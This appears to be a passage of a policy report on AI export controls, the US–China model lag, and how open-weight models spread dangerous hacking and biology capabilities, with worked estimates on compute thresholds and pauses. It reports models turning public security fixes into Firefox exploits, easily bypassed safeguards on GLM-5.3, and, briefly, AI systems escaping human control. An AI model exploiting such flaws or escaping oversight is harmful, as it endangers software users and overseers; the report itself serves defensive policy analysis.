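Chinese models have nevertheless stayed close to American ones. Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, so the lag between open-weight and closed models is a reasonable guide to the gap between the two countries. SemiAnalysis found that a Chinese model matched OpenAI's o1-preview, the first reasoning model, in May 2025, 8.5 months after its release. In 2026, Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2 took six months to match GPT-5.2.

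SemiAnalysis sees Chinese developers catching up faster over time, but its method makes the gap look small. SemiAnalysis measures how long they took to match the first American models of each period, by which time the American companies had released better ones. It also chose the benchmarks partly by taste. Its staff prefer Claude Fable 5 to Kimi K3 for daily work, even though Kimi K3 scores higher on those benchmarks. In *Cut Off*, Leicht put DeepSeek and similar developers six to nine months behind in May 2026 and noted reports that part of their success came from distillation.

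A gap of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a joint British and American government test of Kimi K3's hacking skills in July. On 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, the best closed models gained full control of the program in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the strongest closed models in six or seven. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have had the same advantage.

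If a shortage of chips always leaves a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute, we can expect it to trail the leader by about 7 months. With the newer central estimates for chips, algorithms and spending, the leader's effective compute grows about 52-fold a year, so the lag is ln 10 / ln 52 years. The earlier example used 14-fold growth, which gave a lag of about 10 months. The 7-month estimate is longer than most lags on public tests but close to the eight to ten months on private ones.

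A tenfold shortage therefore sets a rival back by surprisingly little time when the leaders are growing this fast, so a short lag doesn't show that the shortage is harmless. It is also unclear how much of the lag the export controls caused, because Chinese developers might have spent less than the Americans even without them. Many of the chips the controls were supposed to block also got through.

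### What the United States now restricts

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide chip licensing system. In May, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. In December, Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

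The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made this a rule the next month in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Under the rule, BIS considers each licence application separately. The rule limits a seller's shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half of what it ships to American customers. Buyers must also check that no unauthorised party is using the chips remotely.

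Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the third quarter of 2026. It has since stopped shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

Chinese companies also rented chips in other countries. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that a company called Megaspeed filled data centres in Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing time to Chinese technology companies. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to supply chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or certain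 other countries. Data centres already doing so have 90 days to get a licence. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, with an exception for some American companies.

The rule's threshold for significant compute is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s in one data centre or linked group of data centres. That many H100s could supply DeepSeek's 2,788,000 chip-hours in about five months, so a Chinese developer could still rent enough compute to train another V3 without the data centre needing a licence. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would need about 50 times as many chips as the limit allows.

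The limit thus blocks frontier training but still allows training at the scale of V3, and the access effect will keep raising what developers can do within it. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, then two years from now a developer with 760 H100s will be able to do what would take about 6,800 today.

Enforcement may matter more than the exact limit. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports SemiAnalysis's estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. Sastry and colleagues' figures imply that each H100 uses 1.25 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.2 million H100s, before allowing for cooling. Amodei thought in 2025 that smuggling a million chips might be physically difficult. If the estimate is anywhere near right, he was too optimistic about what the controls could stop, although many Chinese companies would be sharing these chips.

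US officials have disagreed about how strict the controls should be. BIS (2026) announced the November rule with an unusual note that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. TechSpot quotes a former State Department official who took this as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule to the end.

The United States has also tried restricting models directly. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it turned the models off for everyone. Such a restriction could slow distillation, which chip controls don't affect, but this one also cut off allied governments and American customers.

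### How controls can delay a rival and also widen a lead

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found that a lasting lead at the frontier depends on better access to compute. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that, on measures with an upper limit, compute controls can only delay a rival. These findings are compatible because the first is about who is ahead, and the second is about whether a rival eventually becomes good enough at a particular task.

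Suppose two countries' developers start with equal effective compute, and controls then work perfectly. The leader's effective compute grows 14-fold a year. The rival has to keep using the chips it already has, so its effective compute grows only through better algorithms, by 2.8-fold a year. The rival therefore takes ln 14 / ln 2.8, or about 2.6, times as long as the leader to reach any given level of effective compute.

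| Year the leader reaches a level | Year the rival reaches it | Delay | Leader's effective compute by then, as a multiple of that level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.6 | 1.6 years | 62 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 3.1 years | 3,800 |
| 3 | 7.7 | 4.7 years | 240,000 |

The rival reaches every level in the table, so the controls only delay any one capability. But each delay is longer than the last, and the leader is further ahead each time the rival reaches a new level. The actual gap has grown much less than this, if at all, because Chinese developers have kept getting chips through purchases, rentals and smuggling, and China also makes some. The leader also can't keep increasing its spending this fast for long.

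For some capabilities, such as France's hydrogen bomb, the delay is what matters. France needed enough computing power to design a working bomb, and better American computers didn't make that bomb less destructive. An AI model that could help a state design a biological weapon might be similar. Export controls are the wrong way to keep such a capability from China permanently, but even a delay of a year or two could give the United States time to prepare.

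Hacking other states' networks is more like a race, so a lead can keep its value for as long as it lasts. Fogelson and colleagues point out that the gap between the United States and China may grow on one measure and shrink on a similar one. Anyone judging the controls should therefore first say which Chinese capabilities the controls are meant to limit.

### One good model and many copies of it

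A country also needs chips to run its models, so a shortage can limit how much it uses even good ones. Heim and Huang estimate that AI companies typically use 60–80% of their compute for deployment, meaning running models for users and other purposes. They think export controls affect deployment more than they affect any single training run, since a developer can usually gather enough chips for one important project.

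Leicht contrasts AI with ordinary software, which a company can supply to another customer at almost no cost. Every additional user of an AI model needs computing power, and even the leading American companies have had to ration access when they ran short of it.

How much the number of copies matters depends on the use. Heim and Huang contrast mass surveillance with tasks that need only one user. Suppose a government wanted a model the size of Kimi K3 to read 10,000 tokens a day about each of a billion people. At two operations per token for each of the model's 104 billion active parameters, the daily total would be

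10^9 × 10^4 × 2 × 1.04 × 10^11 ≈ 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

That would occupy about 81,000 H100s running at 30% of their maximum speed. By contrast, a spy who wants help with one attack can use a single server. Export controls could therefore make mass surveillance much more expensive while doing almost nothing to stop the spy.

However, the computing power needed for surveillance of a fixed quality also falls over time. A model with 7 billion parameters would need only about 5,500 H100s for the same job, and might soon be good enough for most of it. The number of people to watch stays about the same, so a government with a fixed supply of chips could eventually run the whole programme. A shortage of chips lasts longer in work where running more copies of a model always helps, which might include scientific research and searching for software flaws.

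Running more copies of a model can sometimes make up for its lower quality. In the simulated company network, Kimi K3 would need six or seven times as many attempts as the best closed models to achieve the same number of successful attacks. A state with plenty of chips could make those attempts, provided defenders didn't notice the failures. But extra attempts might not help with the browser flaws, where Kimi K3 never gained full control.

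The number of copies a developer can run also affects how good its next model will be. Developers run their models to generate training data, test new ideas and produce the attempts used in reinforcement learning. Heim and Huang point out that R1, despite its efficiency, took significant compute for this kind of work. A shortage of chips for running models could therefore make a Chinese developer's next model weaker.

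Foreign companies can supply some of the missing compute. When Moonshot releases a model's weights, hosting companies in the United States can run it on chips that Moonshot cannot buy. SemiAnalysis reports that one host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. Export controls therefore do little to limit the worldwide use of Chinese models, although the Chinese government could hardly run secret military or surveillance work on American servers.

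The November rule may also restrict training models abroad more than running them there. A Chinese company could rent a few hundred chips in each of many unconnected data centres and stay below the limit in all of them. That would be a poor way to train a frontier model, because the chips need to exchange data constantly, but it could work well for serving customers, whose requests don't depend on one another. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may do something like this, training their models in China and running them overseas.

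## What can be done about capabilities within small actors' reach

Suppose tests show that a frontier developer's new model can do something dangerous, the government finds out, and the developer gives access only to customers it trusts. Oversight has worked as intended, but the capability still keeps getting cheaper to reproduce. If another company releases a comparable model, small actors can have the capability within months, and rules for frontier developers then do little to contain it.

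Governments and companies can build defences before dangerous capabilities come within small actors' reach. They can also restrict other things an attacker needs, such as laboratory materials, or extend compute controls to ever smaller machines.

### Adapting to a capability that will spread

Most AI policy tries to influence which capabilities developers create and who gets them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that this becomes less practical as training gets cheaper, and that society should also prepare for capabilities it can't contain. Such preparation can make misuse harder or less attractive (avoidance), stop it from succeeding (defence), or limit the damage when it succeeds (remedy).

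Suppose a criminal uses a model to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping someone will give away a password. The company can make its employees' names and addresses harder to find (avoidance). It can train employees to recognise such emails and let only a few people open sensitive files (defence). It can also keep false documents on its servers, so that thieves can't trust what they steal (remedy). These measures work whichever model the criminal uses.

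In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner (2025) makes a similar case against trying indefinitely to stop dangerous models from spreading. Toner compares the falling cost of a fixed capability to an imagined fall in the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear bomb. Inspectors could start with a few enrichment plants, but they would end up investigating anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

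Toner would treat the lag as an "adaptation buffer". This resembles the critical period that Heim and Pilz describe, but it begins earlier, when people can clearly foresee a capability. Better forecasts and later open releases therefore both lengthen it. If testers foresee a capability three months before the first closed model has it, and an open-weight model matches that model six months after it appears, defenders have nine months.

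Nine months is a short time for a society to change its habits. Bernardi and colleagues note that governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Toner admits that adaptation could fail if several new threats arrived within a few years, or if someone found a technique that suddenly made already released models much better at hacking. In the second case there would be almost no buffer, because people would already have the models on their computers.

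### When a better model is enough

Defenders usually get the strongest models first. How much this helps depends on how long their lead lasts, how much better their models are, and the offence-defence balance, which is whether attack or defence is easier when both sides have equally capable models.

To see why the size of the lead matters, suppose a program has 100 flaws that an attacker's model could find and use. Defenders search first with a better model, and they find and repair each flaw with probability q. The chance that they leave none is

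q^100.

If q, the chance of repairing each flaw, is 95%, the chance that no flaws remain is less than 1%. If q is 99.9%, it is about 90%. Defenders therefore need a large advantage to make a badly written program safe. Writing software with fewer flaws also helps a great deal. If a program has only ten flaws and q is 95%, the chance that none remain is 60%. These calculations overstate the risk, because an attacker may miss a remaining flaw and many programs have several layers of protection.

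Fogelson and colleagues showed that the leaders' advantage shrinks on any measure with an upper limit, so defenders can't always count on having a much better model. This might not be a disaster for software. If models become nearly perfect at finding flaws, a company can run one on its code before selling it, and an attacker with an equally good model will find little. The danger is greatest for old software that nobody maintains.

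Defenders can't repair human bodies this way, and new vaccines take time to test and make, so in biology they need measures that don't depend on knowing the pathogen in advance. Toner suggests vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, stocks of protective equipment, and better systems for detecting outbreaks. Most of these don't require the best AI model, but they could take years to put in place.

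A lag of a few months is too short for that, so the work has to start when people first foresee the capability. Toner thought models that could help novices make known pathogens had already reached this point by 2025, since OpenAI had said that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so. If so, much of the buffer may already be gone.

### The attempt to protect software in 2026

The best test of this approach so far followed Anthropic's decision to restrict access to Claude Mythos Preview. In April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave the model to large organisations including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone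 unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security.

Finding flaws soon stopped being the hard part. Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical vulnerabilities. Repairs also sped up at Mozilla, Firefox's developer, which fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

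Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the results both to the model and to better techniques for directing models and filtering out false alarms. An organisation without engineers who can do this might get much less from the same model.

Open-source maintainers, who are often volunteers, had more trouble keeping up. According to The Hacker News (2026), reviewers had confirmed 1,726 of the flaws that Mythos Preview reported in open-source software, but maintainers had fixed only 97. If they fixed those in the first six and a half weeks, they would need more than two years to fix the rest at that pace. They probably sped up, since partners have also begun using the model to write fixes. Even so, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar abilities, only about four months after the project began.

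GLM-5.3 came sooner than Anthropic had expected. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. GLM-5.3 followed ten weeks later. It came from only one company, but one release of weights is enough to end the defenders' head start. AISI had warned in July that past lags couldn't show how soon open-weight models would repeat that spring's large improvements.

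The June expansion added about 150 organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare, bringing the total to roughly 200. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands would probably need the most advanced tools. In October it opened a wider programme with three levels of access for security professionals, but by then anyone could download GLM-5.3.

### When a repair helps the attacker

A published fix also shows attackers where the old version of a program is weak, and many users will still be running that version. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) gives the details behind Epoch AI's finding that GLM-5.3 can use such fixes to attack Firefox for about $1,000 an attack. The model succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October.

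Every attack took less than two days, and the fastest took 12 hours. Firefox now ships updates weekly. If developers publish fixes evenly through the week and every fix goes out in the next update, about 70% of fixes would be public for more than two days before users received them, and 93% for more than 12 hours. Weekly updates are therefore too slow to close the gap, although they are much better than monthly ones.

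This complicates the plan to let defenders search first. When a stronger model helps Mozilla find and repair more flaws, Mozilla also publishes more fixes for attackers to study. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and ship them faster. Keeping fixes private is awkward for open-source projects, which normally work in public.

The results don't show that attackers now have an advantage over defenders, and Ament and colleagues make no claim about the overall balance between offence and defence. They spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including preparation and early tests, so a criminal's first attack might cost far more than $1,000. They spent about as much on Google's Chrome without success. GLM-5.3 could also no longer use any flaw that Mozilla had shipped a fix for since April against people with an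 up-to-date browser.

### What secondary developers choose to release

The length of the defenders' head start depends partly on companies such as Z.ai and Moonshot. Z.ai recognised that GLM-5.3 might be dangerous. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. Z.ai had also deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities.

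Two weeks can help a fast defender. At its April pace, Mozilla could fix about 200 bugs in that time. But an organisation that updates its equipment once a year would hardly benefit. The safeguards also proved easy to get past after the release.

Z.ai has a reasonable argument for releasing the model anyway. Baptista and Chen report its view that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not only to the customers of a few closed companies. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* gives some support for this view, reporting that the model-hosting company Hugging Face used the earlier GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, replies that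 a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

Both views could be right, depending on the organisation. An open-weight model helps a skilled security team that Anthropic would have left out, but gives little immediate help to a hospital whose staff can't use it. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders, but conclude that its weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do.

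Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro itself less dangerous. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the new model kept about five-sixths of the improvement.

The 9.5-point drop may matter little to an attacker who can try again. If the model really had an 81% chance of success on each attempt, at least one of two independent attempts would succeed about 96% of the time. Real failures are rarely independent, and some of the drop may come from tasks that the model now can't do at all. Still, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well in AISI's tests as a leading closed model from five months earlier, so removing the material didn't keep it far from the frontier.

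This probably reflects how much hacking depends on general programming skill. A developer can leave out descriptions of attacks, but a model that can't find faults in code would be of little use to programmers. Removing material might work better in biology, where dangerous knowledge may be easier to separate from what most customers want. However, Bernardi and colleagues note that restricting a model's knowledge of virology could also hinder students and scientists trying to fight disease.

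Anyone with the weights can also try to train the removed knowledge back in. This takes more skill and effort than getting around a model's refusals, so removing the knowledge can still deter the least capable attackers.

All of these precautions are voluntary, and the least cautious developer largely determines what small actors can get. Suppose five companies can each train a dangerous open-weight model, and each has an 80% chance of holding it back. If they decide independently, the chance that all five hold back is 0.8^5, or 33%. Rules could raise that chance, but The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' cyber risks doesn't yet appear to cover open-weight models.

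### Controlling the other things an attacker needs

Someone who wants to make a pathogen needs more than advice from a model. They may have to order DNA, obtain equipment and carry out delicate laboratory work. A government can restrict some of these things even when the model is free to download.

DNA synthesis is a promising place for safeguards. Many laboratories order custom DNA from companies, which can check each order against the sequences of dangerous organisms and look into the customer. These checks affect far fewer people than a rule about computers would, and they work the same way whether the customer got the idea from a model, a textbook or a colleague. But a customer can go to a supplier that doesn't check, so governments would need to require checks by suppliers in many countries.

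A trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory suggests that someone with access to an AI model can still be far from able to do harm. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned participants to work with or without help from AI models. The models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks.

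The trial shows why a model's high score on a biology exam is weak evidence of danger. The model may give the right procedure, but a novice still has to carry it out, notice when something goes wrong and correct it.

The trial doesn't show that the models gave no help. If half the novices would have succeeded without AI and 65% with it, a trial of this size, divided into two equal groups, would miss that difference about half the time. A state or terrorist group might also recruit trained biologists, who could use a model's advice better than novices can.

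The models are also old by now, dating from the middle of 2025. If the frontier has kept its earlier pace, it has since risen by about 0.8 units on Ho and colleagues' capability scale, which is more than the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The result may still hold for models that run on a home computer, which have tended to trail the frontier by up to a year, but it is much weaker evidence about the best models that small actors can now rent. Only a new trial could show whether those models help novices more.

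Controls on other inputs are less effective against hacking, since an attacker may need only a computer, a model and an internet connection. Defenders can still control information about unrepaired flaws, which is another reason to keep fixes private until they are ready. Governments can also deter attackers by getting better at tracing and prosecuting them, and Bernardi and colleagues suggest international agreements for this purpose.

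Some attacks may still succeed, so hospitals need backup power, and cities need plans for restarting an electricity grid.

### Extending compute controls to smaller machines

These measures may not be enough if a model is so dangerous that society can't tolerate a single misuse, or if the model might act dangerously by itself. Barnett proposes preventing the training of such models altogether, using the ban and the monitored data centres described earlier, with limits that fall as algorithms improve.

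It would be difficult to lower the limits far enough. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes 100 days on about 39,000 H100 chips. The table shows how long it would be before smaller clusters could train an equally capable model in 100 days.

| H100 chips needed for 100 days | If algorithms improve 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 3.3 years | 1.6 years | 0.9 years |
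| 100 | 5.4 years | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |
| 8 | 7.7 years | 3.7 years | 2.1 years |
| 1 | 9.6 years | 4.6 years | 2.6 years |

Better chips would shorten these times. But many past improvements in algorithms helped large runs more than small ones, so the last rows may take longer than the table shows. A single chip might also lack the memory to train the model.

A rule for clusters of 1,000 chips would mostly affect companies and large research centres, while one for eight chips would cover single servers, which small firms and university groups can own. The last row is close to the point where Barnett's regime fails, when a single consumer graphics card is enough.

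Developers might also get around the limits by connecting many small clusters. Companies and smaller groups are publishing research on training a model across separate sites with less communication between them. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, and using intelligence agencies to find secret projects. Skilled developers might be able to disguise the traffic, though.

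Barnett therefore wants governments to restrict research that makes AI training more efficient. If restrictions slowed algorithmic progress from 10-fold to 2-fold a year, the wait until one H100 was enough would grow from 4.6 years to about 15.

Limits on AI research would be hard to enforce. Barnett suggests that governments track AI researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Relatively few people can currently advance the frontier, so other states might notice if a government recruited many of them for a secret programme. But researchers could move to a country that refused to take part, and governments may not let inspectors into classified laboratories. Limits on human researchers would also achieve much less once AI could do the research. METR concludes that AI probably accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which suggests that this may not be far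 off.

The regime also has to start before anyone trains the dangerous models it is meant to prevent, because a training threshold has no effect on weights that people have already downloaded. It is too late to use training limits against GLM-5.3's hacking abilities, but Barnett is mainly concerned with models that would be far more dangerous.

### The price of stricter controls

With a low limit, a university group studying proteins or a company training a translation model might need permission for work that is now routine. Monitoring could reveal their private data and unpublished ideas. Restrictions on efficiency research would hold back useful AI as well as dangerous AI. Bernardi and colleagues warn that controls on an absolute level of capability could eventually reach individual citizens, which they call impractical and undesirable.

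Supporters of strict controls sometimes cite nuclear weapons as a precedent. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that limiting their spread took an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It also helped that a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is difficult to make. Advanced chips are a similar bottleneck for frontier training today, but a weaker one for any capability that needs fewer of them each year.

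Barnett argues that governments can take some steps now with few drawbacks. They could require new chips to report their location, encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, and keep chip manufacturing in a few countries. People could still use existing models. These steps would let governments impose stricter limits later, whereas if they wait, chips may spread too widely for such limits to work. Nobody knows when chips will have spread that far, which Barnett considers a reason to act early.

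Renting servers gives cloud companies and governments more power over research. A scientist who rents a server, rather than owning one, can run an unpopular project only if the provider's rules allow it. A government could also use monitoring built for emergencies against its critics. Courts and independent inspectors could limit these abuses, but the risk grows as more people are supervised.

Toner and Barnett disagree less than their proposals suggest, because they have different dangers in mind. Toner writes about people misusing AI, and society has some experience handling the misuse of other technologies. She explicitly leaves out the danger that AI systems escape human control, and doubts that adaptation would work as well there. Barnett considers risks up to human extinction, which would leave nobody to adapt.

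For attacks that society can survive and learn from, defence and controls on other inputs look better than monitoring every small cluster. The case for Barnett's regime is stronger if a single model could do irreversible damage. But the regime would then have to stop the first such model, which would most likely come from a developer with a great deal of compute. Governments would get most of the benefit while the limits were still high, and would bear most of the burden later, as they tried to keep the same model from everyone else.

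### Why a pause among the leaders weakens

The leading developers could instead agree to pause training of more capable models. At first, only a handful of companies would need to take part, and universities and small firms would not be restricted. But the cost of matching the most capable existing models would keep falling.

On the newer central estimates, compute efficiency improves about 15-fold a year. A model that costs $100 million to train when the pause begins would cost about $6.7 million after one year, $450,000 after two and $30,000 after three. At the slower rate in the original worked example, 3.92-fold a year, the same model would cost only about $1.7 million after three years. By then, an agreement among five companies would leave out many developers able to reach and pass the frontier.

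The pause might slow these developers too. Leading companies discover many of the methods that others later use, and smaller companies train on the outputs of the leaders' models. If the leaders stopped improving, the others would have less to copy. Nobody has measured how large this effect would be, and companies that had relied on copying might do more of their own research.

If the leading developers pause just before creating a dangerous capability, and a secondary developer six months behind continues at its usual pace, the capability will appear about six months later than it otherwise would have, however long the leaders wait. Delaying it further requires the secondary developer to pause too, and then the next developer behind it.

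If the leaders already have the capability, a pause doesn't remove it and shrinks their lead. Defenders who rely on having better models than attackers would be in a worse position each month. For hacking, the leaders might do more good by continuing to improve the models they give to defenders, or by using chips freed by a pause to search for software flaws and fix them. A pause makes more sense for dangers that a better model does little to prevent, such as an engineered pathogen or a system that its own developer can't control.

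Even then, the time is useful only if people spend it on vaccines, safety research or whatever else the danger requires. A pause of a few months could rest on an agreement among the leading companies. A pause of several years would need to include secondary developers in several countries, who would want proof that their rivals had stopped too. Governments could hardly provide that proof without the kind of monitoring Barnett proposes.
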